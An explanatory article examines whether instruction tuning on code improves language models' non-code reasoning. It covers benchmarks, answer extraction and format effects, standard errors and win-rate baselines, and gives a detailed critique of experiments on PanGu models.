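# Does instruction tuning on code improve the general reasoning of language models?

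## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build one in stages. During pre-training, they run it over a very large collection of documents (about 300 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020) and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is called a base model. Base models learn grammar, facts and, in recent years, a good deal of programming, but they continue documents and do not dependably answer questions. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

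In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response and train the base model further on them until it responds to requests. The pairs can be about anything. Those whose response is or contains a program are code instruction data.

Several research groups have reported that models tuned on code instruction data also do better on tests that involve no programming, such as math word problems, puzzles about family relations, or questions about whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips. Transfer is a change in performance on kinds of tasks absent from the tuning data. It is still unclear how much of the reported transfer is real and whether it comes from better reasoning.

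### The tuning step

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, write out the usual training objective. Let $x$ be the tokens of the instruction and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the response. Tuning lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and the loss is $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02. If training raises those probabilities, the loss falls. The sum runs over the response only: the instruction influences every prediction but adds no term of its own.

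A text pair might have the instruction "Suggest a polite way to turn down a dinner invitation" and the response "Thank the host, say that you already have plans that evening, and offer another date." A code pair, modeled on a sample function that Waheed and colleagues print, might ask for a program that drops the vowels from a word and puts a dot before every other letter. The response would be something like this:

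```python
def dot_consonants(word):
    # skip vowels, keep everything else
    out = ""
    for letter in word.lower():
        if letter not in "aeiouy":
            out += "." + letter
    return out
```

*The function goes through the word letter by letter, so "Tour" becomes ".t.r".*

The training loss weights every token in this response equally, whether it belongs to the loop, the indentation, the comment or the closing explanation. Training doesn't run the program, so a version with a bug would still give a usable loss. If the tuned model later does better on word problems, any of these parts could be responsible, and much of the disagreement about code tuning is over which one is.

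### What the claim says

The weak version of the claim is that a base model scores higher on reasoning tests after tuning on code. This is easy to show, but we learn little from it, because tuning on almost any instructions helps a base model answer what it is asked. *Not All Code Is Equal* (Twist, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a natural-language baseline because fine-tuning can noticeably shift reasoning scores whatever the data.

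The version worth testing needs a text-tuned control, meaning the same base model tuned on an equal amount of instruction data without code. Write $S(M, D)$ for the score of base model $M$ on non-code reasoning tests after tuning on dataset $D$. The claim is then

$$S(M, D_{\text{code}}) > S(M, D_{\text{text}}), \qquad |D_{\text{code}}| = |D_{\text{text}}|$$

and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*, who made this comparison on six model families, report gains of 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points.

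The control removes much, but not all, of the ambiguity. In practice, "equal amount" means an equal number of pairs (8,087 per dataset for Twist and colleagues, 120,000 for Waheed and colleagues), which can contain quite different numbers of response tokens. Waheed and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write their code responses but sampled their text pairs from an existing collection, OpenHermes 2.5, so some of the difference between code and text could come from who wrote the responses. The evidence is also limited in scale, since the models in these three studies have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

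Code also appears in pre-training data and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its own attempt passes an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program. Results from those stages are relevant to the claim, but they measure the effect of a different intervention.

Models solve more problems when they can write and run programs, which is easy to confuse with the claim but needs no further tuning. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary instruction-tuned models a Python environment and let them alternate between prose and code, returning each program's output to the model. They also put two solved examples in the prompt, which the model had generated while working on five practice problems. DeepSeek V3's average over eight tasks rose from 39.6 to 67.2 with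 no change to its parameters. DeepSeek R1, its counterpart with extra training in long reasoning, averaged 54.7.

In a system like that, the interpreter carries out part of the task, so the benefit may disappear without it. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to reason with a code interpreter, and their performance dropped significantly when they could no longer execute code. Code is also not always better than text for reasoning. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) compares seven methods on six models, and no method was best on every task for any model. On a test of reasoning about dates, the models did worse when they used code.

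The claim about instruction tuning concerns models that answer without a code interpreter, mostly in ordinary prose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked at the questions that their text-tuned models got wrong and their code-tuned models got right. For two Llama models with 13 billion parameters, 81% and 91% of the corrected answers contained no code. This makes it unlikely that the models improved simply by writing code to solve the questions, but it doesn't show whether they reasoned better or just presented their answers better.

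### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to two publications from the end of 2022. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models under the same conditions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, OpenAI's programming model code-davinci-002 got 52.1% right, the related text-davinci-002 got 35.0%, and no other model passed 16%. The pattern held for artificial reasoning puzzles in plain English, where the same two models scored 72.7% and 65.1% and the next text model scored 29.4%.

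A few weeks later, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published a blog post, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, on where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models got their abilities. One of these was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before its answer. They argued by elimination. The original GPT-3 had no training on code and could not reason this way. An early successor, text-davinci-001, had instruction tuning but presumably no code, and did it poorly. Code-davinci-002 and Google's PaLM, both trained on code, could do it, though code made up only about 5% of PaLM's training data. They concluded that complex reasoning was "likely to be a magical side product of training on code."

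Fu and colleagues called their observations correlations and said there was no hard evidence of a cause. They proposed a cleaner comparison between three models of 11 to 12 billion parameters, which nobody had yet made. By their account, OpenAI produced text-davinci-002 by instruction-tuning code-davinci-002, so the "text" model in second place on HELM was derived from a code model. This fits the conjecture, but it also means that the two striking scores come from related models. Fu and colleagues thought that these models probably had a different base model from the original GPT-3, with newer training data and a longer context window, and either difference might have raised the scores.

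*StarCoder* (2023) provides more evidence of the same type. It reports that the open model StarCoderBase generally beat other models with released weights on HELM's reasoning tasks. The paper attributes this to the mixture of code and natural language in the model's training data, but labels that explanation as speculation.

In their 2022 post, Fu and colleagues attributed the effect of code to pre-training, where later experiments have varied the share of code directly. They did not say that instruction tuning on code would improve reasoning. They thought instruction tuning brings out abilities the model already has. Their main reason was that models receive so little of it. OpenAI had reported about 77,000 instruction examples, and instruction tuning for Flan-PaLM, a Google model, used 0.4% as much computation as pre-training. If Fu and colleagues were right, tuning on code should not be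 able to add much either, which conflicts with the later claim that it improves reasoning. That claim takes its intuition from the 2022 argument but doesn't follow from it.

Researchers have offered several reasons why code in particular might help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues said that code is logically consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary text. Twist and colleagues said that a program must spell out control flow, branching and intermediate computation. Fu and colleagues compared procedural programming to solving a task step by step, and object-oriented programming to breaking a complex task into simpler ones. They also reported a suggestion by Peter Liu, then at Google Brain, that code forces a model to keep track of things that appeared much earlier, such as an open bracket or a function definition.

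These are fairly loose hypotheses. They describe the properties of code but don't show what a model learns from it. Ordinary writing can also have several of these properties. A good recipe, for example, is explicit, ordered and unambiguous. If explicit steps are what matters, training on numbered instructions in English should work about as well as training on programs.

### Three explanations and what they predict

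Code may teach procedures that transfer to other problems, such as splitting a task into parts or tracking a value as it changes. *CodeI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes this view, describing "universal reasoning primitives" in code, including state-space searching and modular decomposition.

Code tuning may improve a model's scores without teaching it anything new about how to solve problems. The model may learn to present its answers in a way that scores better, even though it solves no more problems than before (format learning), or it may start to use an ability it already had after pre-training (elicitation).

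Responses in code datasets often include prose explanations, in comments and in the text around the program. These explanations, rather than the code itself, may improve the model's reasoning. If so, training on the same explanations without the programs should improve it about as much.

All three are compatible with a higher score for the code-tuned model. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one part of the experiment and checking whether that model still outscores the text-tuned control.

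| Explanation | Researchers corrupt the code | Researchers fix the answer format for both models | Researchers remove the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable procedures | The lead shrinks or disappears | The lead remains | Most of the lead remains |
| Format or elicitation | The lead remains if the layout survives | The part due to format disappears; a part due to elicitation may remain | Little changes, unless the prose was what prompted the model to write out its steps |
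| Explanatory text | The lead remains if the prose is intact | The lead remains | The lead disappears |

Format learning and elicitation differ in the middle column, so it matters to keep them separate. A model that could always solve a problem, but gets it right only now that it writes out its steps, does solve more problems than before. Whether to call that "improved reasoning" is partly a choice of words. The answer may not matter to someone who only wants a more accurate model, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to collect more code data, because a cheaper method might bring out the same ability.

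Prompting is the obvious alternative to tuning that takes less compute. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) rewrote natural-language questions as code and gave them to models already trained on both text and code, without tuning them. The code version did better in 11 of 15 comparisons, by 8.53 points on average. Where the text version did better, its average margin was 4.23 points. The rewriting added no information to the questions, so the models must have had the ability already. But some of the difference had to do with which answers the models tended to give. On one dataset, Mistral never answered "not enough information" with the text prompt but did with the code prompt. The result shows that code can elicit an existing ability, but it can't show that elicitation accounts for the gains from tuning.

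If code teaches models procedures, then practice in following what a program does should help more than ordinary code data, which only trains a model to write programs. A model could get good at writing programs without ever following what they do. Li and colleagues train models to follow programs through execution prediction, in which the model states a program's output from its input, or a possible input from its output.

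Real experiments will give less clear results than the table predicts. The explanations could each account for part of the gain, in which case every intervention would reduce it but none would remove it. Deleting the written explanations from the responses also shortens them, so the model trains on fewer tokens. "Corrupted code" can also mean very different things. Waheed and colleagues rename every variable to a placeholder such as var_1, which leaves the program's logic intact. They also replace keywords with nonsense words, which stops the program from running but preserves the order of its steps, and a model could still learn from that order. A lead that survives either change is therefore weak evidence against transferable procedures. Stronger evidence would require programs that look normal but have the wrong steps.

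## The benchmarks, and how a score can rise without better reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Studies of code tuning use more than a dozen benchmarks, some of which are much better evidence of transfer than others. A few are close to programming exercises, and several are so hard for small models that scores are barely above zero. On most benchmarks, a model can also gain points without solving more problems if the scoring program starts to find answers that it used to miss.

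### What the tests contain

| Type | Test | Item in the style of the test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Last-letter concatenation | Join the last letters of the words in "Elena Park". | ak |
| Symbolic | Coin flip | A coin is heads up. Dana flips it. Omar does not flip it. Is it still heads up? | No |
| Logical | CLUTRR | Luis picked up his son Tom and then phoned his own mother, Rosa. What is Rosa's relationship to Tom? | Grandmother |
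| Logical | bAbI | Frogs are afraid of herons. Otto is a frog. What is Otto afraid of? | Herons |
| Logical | List Functions | 6, 2, 9 becomes 2, 9. And 4, 4, 1, 8 becomes 4, 1, 8. What does 7, 3, 5 become? | 3, 5 |
| Logical | LogiQA | All the guides speak French. Some guides are students. Which must be true? (A) All students speak French. (B) Some students speak French. (C) All guides are students. (D) No student speaks French. | B |
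| Logical | ZebraLogic | Ana, Bo and Cy live in houses 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Ana lives in house 2. The dog's owner lives directly to the left of Ana. Bo has no dog. Who lives where? | Cy, Ana, Bo |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Rolls cost 2 dollars each. Nadia buys six rolls and a 5-dollar pie and pays with a 20-dollar bill. How much change does she get? | 3 dollars |
| Mathematics | SVAMP | Jo has 8 pens and 3 books and gives away 5 pens. How many pens are left? | 3 |
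| Mathematics | MATH500 | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3? | 67 |
| Mathematics | AIME | What is the remainder when 7 to the power 2026 is divided by 1,000? | 649 |

*Invented items, mostly shorter than the real ones.*

The symbolic tasks come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized reasoning traces. A short script can generate any number of items. For *GLM-130B* (2022), for example, researchers randomly paired common first names and surnames from census data. The items are usually easy, though: Zhang, Chen and colleagues used two to four words or coin flips. In 2022 the largest PaLM model already solved nearly all items with two words or two flips when it wrote out its steps, though it did less well on longer ones. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) objects that many reasoning tests need very few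 steps, and describes harder versions. In one, the position of the letter to take depends on the word's place in the list, so the third word contributes its third letter.

Last-letter concatenation is also very close to programming. It takes one line of Python:

```python
"".join(word[-1] for word in words)
```

*Code Prompting* (2023) even poses the last-letter task as a request for Python code. Code data contains many programs that split words into letters, so a gain on this task is weak evidence of transfer, even when the model answers in prose. Models also read tokens rather than letters, so finding a last letter depends on knowing how a token is spelled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that code tuning improves such skills more easily than others.

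List Functions has the same weakness. The model sees pairs of input and output lists, works out the rule and applies it to a new list, so the task is a programming puzzle that involves no code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also test first-letter concatenation and reversing a list, so four of the twelve tasks in their average are string or list manipulation. Coin flip is a borderline case, because tracking the coin is like updating a true-or-false variable, but the question is written as a brief story in English.

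CLUTRR, the bAbI deduction task, LogiQA and the word problems look much less like code, so gains there would be better evidence of improved reasoning. In CLUTRR, the model has to combine family relations that the story mentions separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list 21 possible relations in the prompt, so a random guess is right about 5% of the time. bAbI also has an induction task, in which the model is told that Greta is a goose and is gray, and that Hans is a goose, and is asked what color Hans is. The expected answer, gray, is a reasonable guess but not a valid deduction, so a model that gives only answers that follow logically may lose points.

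The mathematics sets run from primary school to competition level. SVAMP items often contain a number that has nothing to do with the answer, like the number of books in the table's example. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year across two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing adds almost nothing to a score.

Three further sets cover many subjects and are meant to be hard:

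- GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options. One item in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible energy differences. The model has to pick the one large enough to tell the states apart. The shorter lifetime, a billionth of a second, blurs an energy level by somewhat less than a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option is larger than that. "Diamond" is a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not.
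- *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaces each task of an older collection, BIG-Bench Hard, with a more difficult one that needs similar reasoning. A very short item of this type would be: Ada always tells the truth, Ben says that Ada lies, and Cleo says that Ben lies; does Cleo tell the truth? (Yes.) Other tasks, such as sorting words, are again close to programming.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Asking how many different groups have 16 elements (14, if groups with the same structure count once) would be one of the easier questions.

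### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Leading models score close to 100% on several of these tests. Artificial Analysis reports top scores of 99.4% on its *MATH-500 Benchmark*, 99.0% on its *AIME 2025 Benchmark* and 96.3% on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI, another evaluator, no longer runs *MATH 500*, *AIME* or *GPQA Diamond* on new models, because the scores have saturated.

The other two broad sets leave more room for improvement, but less than they did. When *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* appeared in 2025, the best reasoning model scored 54.2%. Google's Gemma 4 31B now leads LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a leaderboard with only nine models, with 74.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, leading models gained 30 points in one year, according to Stanford HAI (2026). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable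 5.2 with tools.

The models in the controlled studies of code tuning are far from these figures. Twist and colleagues tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters after tuning on each of their datasets:

| Test | Best score of a leading model | Range in Twist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.4% | 2.2–64.8% |
| GPQA | 96.3% (Diamond subset) | 0.9–29.7% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 74.4% | 0.4–15.7% (a smaller version) |
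| Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2% (with tools) | 0.3–3.1% |

These models solve so few problems on Humanity's Last Exam that there is hardly any reasoning to improve. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is not much better, since many of the small models score below the chance rate of 8.83% given in Wizwand's *Reasoning on BigBench Extra Hard*. GSM8K is too easy for the largest of the six models, Qwen2.5-14B, which scored between 93% and 98% after every kind of code tuning. The informative results are between these extremes, mostly from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH500. Those two tests could hardly show an improvement from code tuning in current leading models, even if there were one.

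Most of these GPQA scores are below the 25% or so that a model would get by picking one of the four options at random. In one case Mistral-7B got 0.9%. If the questions came with their options, as they normally do, weak reasoning can't explain scores this low. A likelier explanation is that the scoring program could not read many of the answers.

### From a response to a score

Researchers turn responses into scores in three main ways, and format matters in each of them.

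**Likelihood of each option.** For multiple-choice questions, the researcher doesn't need the model to write anything. Let $x$ be the question and $o = (o_1, \dots, o_m)$ the tokens of one option. The scoring program computes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

for every option and takes the one with the highest value as the model's answer. Every question gets a readable answer this way. But the result can depend on how the options are written. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2, and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. The sums are −1.61 and −2.04, so the short option wins. If the researcher divides by the number of tokens, the long one wins, with −0.51 per token. Tuning can also change how likely the model finds a certain style of answer, whatever its content. And because the model writes no steps, this method misses any benefit that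 comes from better reasoning traces.

In **exact match** scoring, a program looks for the answer in a particular place in the model's full response and compares it with the correct one. For GPQA, Vals AI tells the model to finish with "The correct answer is" and its choice in parentheses. The program accepts four patterns, such as "answer is (C)" and "Answer: (C)". Under those patterns, a model that reasons correctly but ends with "the answer is C" or "so I would choose (C)" gets no credit.

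Other programs are less strict. Twist and colleagues tell the model to put its answer inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command but also accept some other common markers. They use a library that compares mathematical expressions. The program in UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026* removes the box command and compares the numbers. Waheed and colleagues use exact match for the open-ended math sets GSM8K and HRM8K, and accuracy for LogiQA and their other multiple-choice tests.

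**Extraction by a second model.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave each question and response to GPT-3.5 and told it to copy out the final answer, or write "none" if it found none. This method handles many more layouts, but the second model can make mistakes. If a response contains a correct program but no output, GPT-3.5 might write "none", or it might work out the output itself, and the tuned model would then get credit for an answer it didn't state. Such errors may not be equally common for code-tuned and text-tuned models.

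Response length can affect the score under both methods that need a written response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, while Twist and colleagues allowed 16,384. A rambling or repetitive response may reach the limit before it gives an answer, so tuning that only shortens responses can raise a model's score.

The wording around the question can matter just as much. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the same trained model with different prompt templates. It scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the template from training and 3.2% with another. A different prompt can also change how the model reasons, so the gap may not come only from how its answers were read. Set-up can affect large models' scores too. GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH500 in Artificial Analysis' results and 96.0% in those of Vals AI, though the two may have used different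 settings for how long the model reasons.

### Splitting the score into two factors

When unreadable answers count as wrong, the score $S$ is the product of two factors:

$$S = r \times a, \qquad r = \frac{\text{readable answers}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad a = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{readable answers}}$$

Suppose that researchers give 1,000 word problems to a text-tuned and a code-tuned model and get these results:

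| | Text-tuned | Code-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 400 | 800 |
| Correct answers | 240 | 480 |
| Readable share $r$ | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy among readable answers $a$ | 60% | 60% |
| Score $S$ | 24% | 48% |

The code-tuned model's score is twice as high only because its $r$ is higher. It puts its answer in the right place more often, but those answers are correct at exactly the same rate as the other model's. This would be pure format learning. Something similar may have happened to Mistral-7B in the tests by Twist and colleagues. After tuning on ordinary text, it scored 0.0% on a set of 401 arithmetic problems, although it could very probably still add.

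$a$ can differ between two models that reason equally well, because the program may be able to read their answers to different questions. Suppose both models would solve 80% of 500 easy questions and 40% of 500 hard ones. For the text-tuned model, the program can read 300 answers to easy questions but only 100 to hard ones, perhaps because the responses to hard questions run into the length limit. That gives 240 + 40 = 280 correct answers out of 400, so $a$ is 70%. For the code-tuned model, it can read 400 of each, which gives 320 + 160 = 480 out of 800, so $a$ is 60%. The code-tuned model therefore seems to reason worse, though a different mix of easy and hard questions among the readable answers could make it seem to reason better.

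Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing $a$ only on questions where both models gave a readable answer, or by making nearly all of both models' answers readable. Even then, they can't tell from a higher $a$ whether tuning drew out procedures the model already had or taught it new ones, since both lead to more correct answers.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, so part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating evaluations as experiments and reporting their statistical uncertainty. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

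$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true value is within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time. With $p = 0.5$ and the 30 questions of one year's AIME, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30} = 0.091$, or 9.1 percentage points. A score of 50% is then compatible with anything from 32% to 68%. With 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.6 points and the range is 47% to 53%.

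The difference between two models' scores combines the errors in both. If both models score around 50% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.6^2}$, or about 2.2 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. If both answer the same questions, researchers can estimate the difference more precisely by counting only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that only the code-tuned model gets 80 questions right, only the text-tuned model gets 50 right, and they agree on the rest. The lead is still 3 points, but its standard error is about 1.1, so luck is a much less plausible explanation.

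Averaging over many tests also reduces the effect of luck in the choice of questions. For the twelve tasks of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the standard error is at most about 0.4 points for the average score and about 0.6 for the difference between two models. These limits assume 600 coin-flip questions, the lower of the two numbers the paper gives (the other is 1,500). The smallest gain it reports, 1.5 points, is therefore probably more than luck.

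A score may come from only part of a benchmark. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, but in the results of Twist and colleagues, every GSM8K score after code tuning is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests they tested these models on only 200 questions. The scores after text tuning don't follow this pattern and are consistent with the full set. With 200 questions and a score of 88%, the standard error is 2.3 points, which is larger than many of the score differences between their code datasets.

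The formula can also underestimate the standard error. Multiple answers sampled for the same question are not independent, and *evalci* (2026) notes that the correct standard error can then be more than three times the usual one. The same paper reanalyzes a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The formula also ignores random variation in training. Two models tuned on the same data in a different order will not get identical scores, and measuring how much the scores vary requires repeated training runs.

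Some claims count wins, so they need a different check. Suppose researchers compare $n$ settings and count a win whenever one of $k$ chosen settings comes first. If all the settings are equally good, each is equally likely to come first, so chance alone gives a win rate of $k/n$.

Twist and colleagues report that in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%, at least one of five datasets with a limited range of code complexity beat the single dataset with mixed complexity. If complexity made no difference, the mixed dataset would come first one time in six, so we would expect at least one of the others to beat it in $24 \times 5/6 = 20$ comparisons. Complexity may still matter, but this count is no evidence that it does.

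Waheed and colleagues compare code tuning, text tuning, a half-and-half mixture, and no tuning. They count a win when either code tuning or the mixture comes first, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They report win rates of 64% for natural-language tasks and 86% for math and code understanding. But if any kind of tuning helps, the untuned model is less likely to come first. If it never did, the chance rate would be 67%, because two of the three remaining settings count as wins. The natural-language result would then be no better than chance, though the math and code result would still be clearly above it.

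Choosing the best of several settings also inflates a gain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 1.5 points for Llama-3, but this is with the better of two datasets, which is half code and half text. With the all-code dataset, the gain was 1.2 points.

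## Experiments that replace ordinary text with code in the tuning data

The simplest way to test the claim is to tune the same base model twice, with and without code, and compare the scores. Two papers that did this reached different conclusions, although their results conflict less. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that code in the tuning data mainly helps with programming, and that general reasoning benefits more from code in pre-training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found higher average reasoning scores after code tuning in every model they tried.

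### Adding code to the tuning data of a text-only model

PanGu is a family of Chinese language models. Ma and colleagues tuned two of them, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, both pre-trained on text. They also pre-trained their own 2.6-billion-parameter model, CodePanGu, on 100 GB of text and 50 GB of Python code.

For tuning, they collected 52,000 text pairs generated by GPT-4, 200,000 text pairs from standard language tasks such as reading comprehension, and 150,000 code pairs. The code pairs include CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 machine-generated programming exercises, and the training questions of two programming benchmarks, CosQA and MBPP.

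Ma and colleagues tuned the PanGu models on either text alone or text and code. They don't give the size of each mixture, but their mixing schedules have five text pairs for every three code pairs, the same ratio as in the full collections. So the models tuned with code probably trained on all the text and all the code, about 60% more pairs than the models tuned on text alone. The claim requires a comparison between datasets of equal size, so if these sizes are right, a gain could come simply from the extra training.

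Four of their six tests cover general reasoning: logic questions from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions; legal questions from China's judicial examination (JEC-QA); science questions (ScienceQA); and analogies from the Chinese civil service examination (E-KAR). The other two involve programming. In CosQA, the model judges whether a piece of code answers a query, and in MBPP it writes short Python programs.

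In one of the logic questions, paraphrased here, three teachers predict the results of a sports test, and exactly one of them is right. Teacher A predicts that not everyone will fail, teacher B that someone will fail, and teacher C that the class president and the study representative will both pass. If C were right, A would be too, so C is wrong and at least one of those two students fails. That makes B right, so A is wrong and everyone fails.

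The models had no chance to write out steps like these. Except on MBPP, Ma and colleagues put each answer option into a template together with the question and computed the perplexity of the resulting text $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})\right)$$

The option with the lowest perplexity, meaning the highest probability per token under the model, counts as the model's answer. This is a form of likelihood scoring.

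| Base model | Tuning data | Logic | Law | Science | Analogies | CosQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu 2.6B | None | 36.36 | 27.00 | 45.93 | 32.24 | 47.02 | 0.52 |
| PanGu 2.6B | Text | 36.36 | 25.20 | 44.45 | 30.45 | 45.20 | 0.00 |
| PanGu 2.6B | Text and code | 40.90 | 26.10 | 43.44 | 28.66 | 48.18 | 5.61 |
| PanGu 13B | None | 45.45 | 27.00 | 45.18 | 35.52 | 46.85 | 1.34 |
| PanGu 13B | Text | 40.90 | 24.50 | 42.94 | 26.27 | 47.52 | 0.00 |
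| PanGu 13B | Text and code | 40.90 | 26.40 | 43.41 | 27.46 | 51.99 | 1.88 |
| CodePanGu 2.6B | None | 40.90 | 28.70 | 46.06 | 36.12 | 50.50 | 5.06 |
| CodePanGu 2.6B | Text and code | 40.90 | 27.10 | 41.90 | 27.20 | 52.48 | 24.88 |

*Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for MBPP, where they measure how closely the wording of a program matches a reference solution.*

In the smaller PanGu model, adding code raised the scores for logic and law but lowered those for science and analogies. In the larger one, the logic score stayed the same and the other three rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Ma and colleagues call these results "different trends" and conclude that code may be less effective in tuning than in pre-training.

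The smaller model's logic gain almost certainly comes from one more correct answer. The dataset listing on Hugging Face puts 204 of C-Eval's 231 logic questions in the test set. Another five are worked examples, which leaves 22 for validation. C-Eval doesn't release the test answers, and Ma and colleagues use development sets when no test set is public, so they probably used those 22. All their logic scores match a set of that size, since 7, 8, 9 and 10 correct answers out of 22 give 31.8%, 36.4%, 40.9% and 45.5%. With so few questions, the standard error of each score is about 10 percentage points.

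The other differences are also small. The analogy scores are consistent with a set of 335 questions, which would mean that with code added, the smaller model answered six fewer correctly and the larger one four more. The legal scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On CosQA, where the answer is either "correct" or "wrong", the scores are between 45% and 53%, which is also close to chance. Models that solve so few of the questions can't show much of an effect in either direction.

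Tuning itself seems to have hurt performance on law, science and analogies, where every tuned model scored lower than its own base model, whether or not the tuning data included code. Ma and colleagues suggest that broad instruction data makes models answer more comprehensively but reason less well. But tuning also changes the probabilities a model assigns to different phrasings, so the scores may have dropped because the test templates suited the tuned models less well.

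### Is pre-training the better stage for code?

The evidence for including code in pre-training comes from comparing CodePanGu with the PanGu model of the same size before either was tuned. CodePanGu scored 1.7 points higher on law, 3.9 on analogies and 0.1 on science, and it got one more logic question right. To check whether any extra data would have had the same effect, Ma and colleagues added 50 GB of text to the pre-training data of the smaller PanGu model. Its scores on the four general tests rose by at most 0.3 points.

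That is a useful control, but they didn't run the equivalent for tuning, which would have added 150,000 text pairs. CodePanGu was pre-trained on 50 GB of code, a third of its data by size, while the 150,000 short exercises used in tuning contain far less code. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the stage at which code is added from the effect of how much is added. CodePanGu also has a larger token vocabulary than PanGu (about 130,000 entries instead of 40,000), and its text is a reconstruction of PanGu's training text rather than the same files.

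Ma and colleagues report that all the pre-training differences are statistically significant, but their *p*-values are hard to believe. For logic, the value is 0.000004, although CodePanGu got only one more question right than the smaller PanGu model and one fewer than the larger one. The researchers ran the test on "predicted scores". If these were the perplexities, a low *p*-value would show that the models assign different likelihoods to the same text, which is unsurprising, but not that one answers more questions correctly.

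Ma and colleagues tuned CodePanGu on text and code but not on text alone, so their design doesn't test whether code tuning adds anything to a model already pre-trained on code. That is the practical question, because most base models are now pre-trained on a good deal of code.

Their results on reasoning traces don't fill this gap, because they come only from untuned models. When the input included a written explanation, the smaller PanGu model rose from 45.93% to 68.76% on science questions, and CodePanGu rose from 46.06% to 70.30%. On analogies, they reached 69.55% and 72.84%. But the models didn't produce these explanations, and an explanation can give the answer away. One analogy question asks which option has the same relationship as speed, time and distance. The explanation includes the fact that an interest rate times the principal gives the interest, and then rejects the other options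 one by one. With explanations, CodePanGu's lead grew on science but shrank slightly on analogies, so there is little sign that pre-training on code made explanations more useful.

Finally, Ma and colleagues varied the order of the tuning data for CodePanGu. The share of code stayed constant, rose from 30% to 50%, or fell from 50% to 30%, with the same overall mixture each time. The falling schedule was best for logic and both programming tests, and they conclude that a changing mixture helps models learn reasoning step by step. This is a generous reading, because the falling schedule beat the constant mixture by only 9 correct answers to 7 on logic and by 5 answers out of 604 on CosQA, and the constant mixture was best on law, science and analogies. CodePanGu's tuned scores in the table above come from the falling schedule, so they also reflect a choice among three runs.

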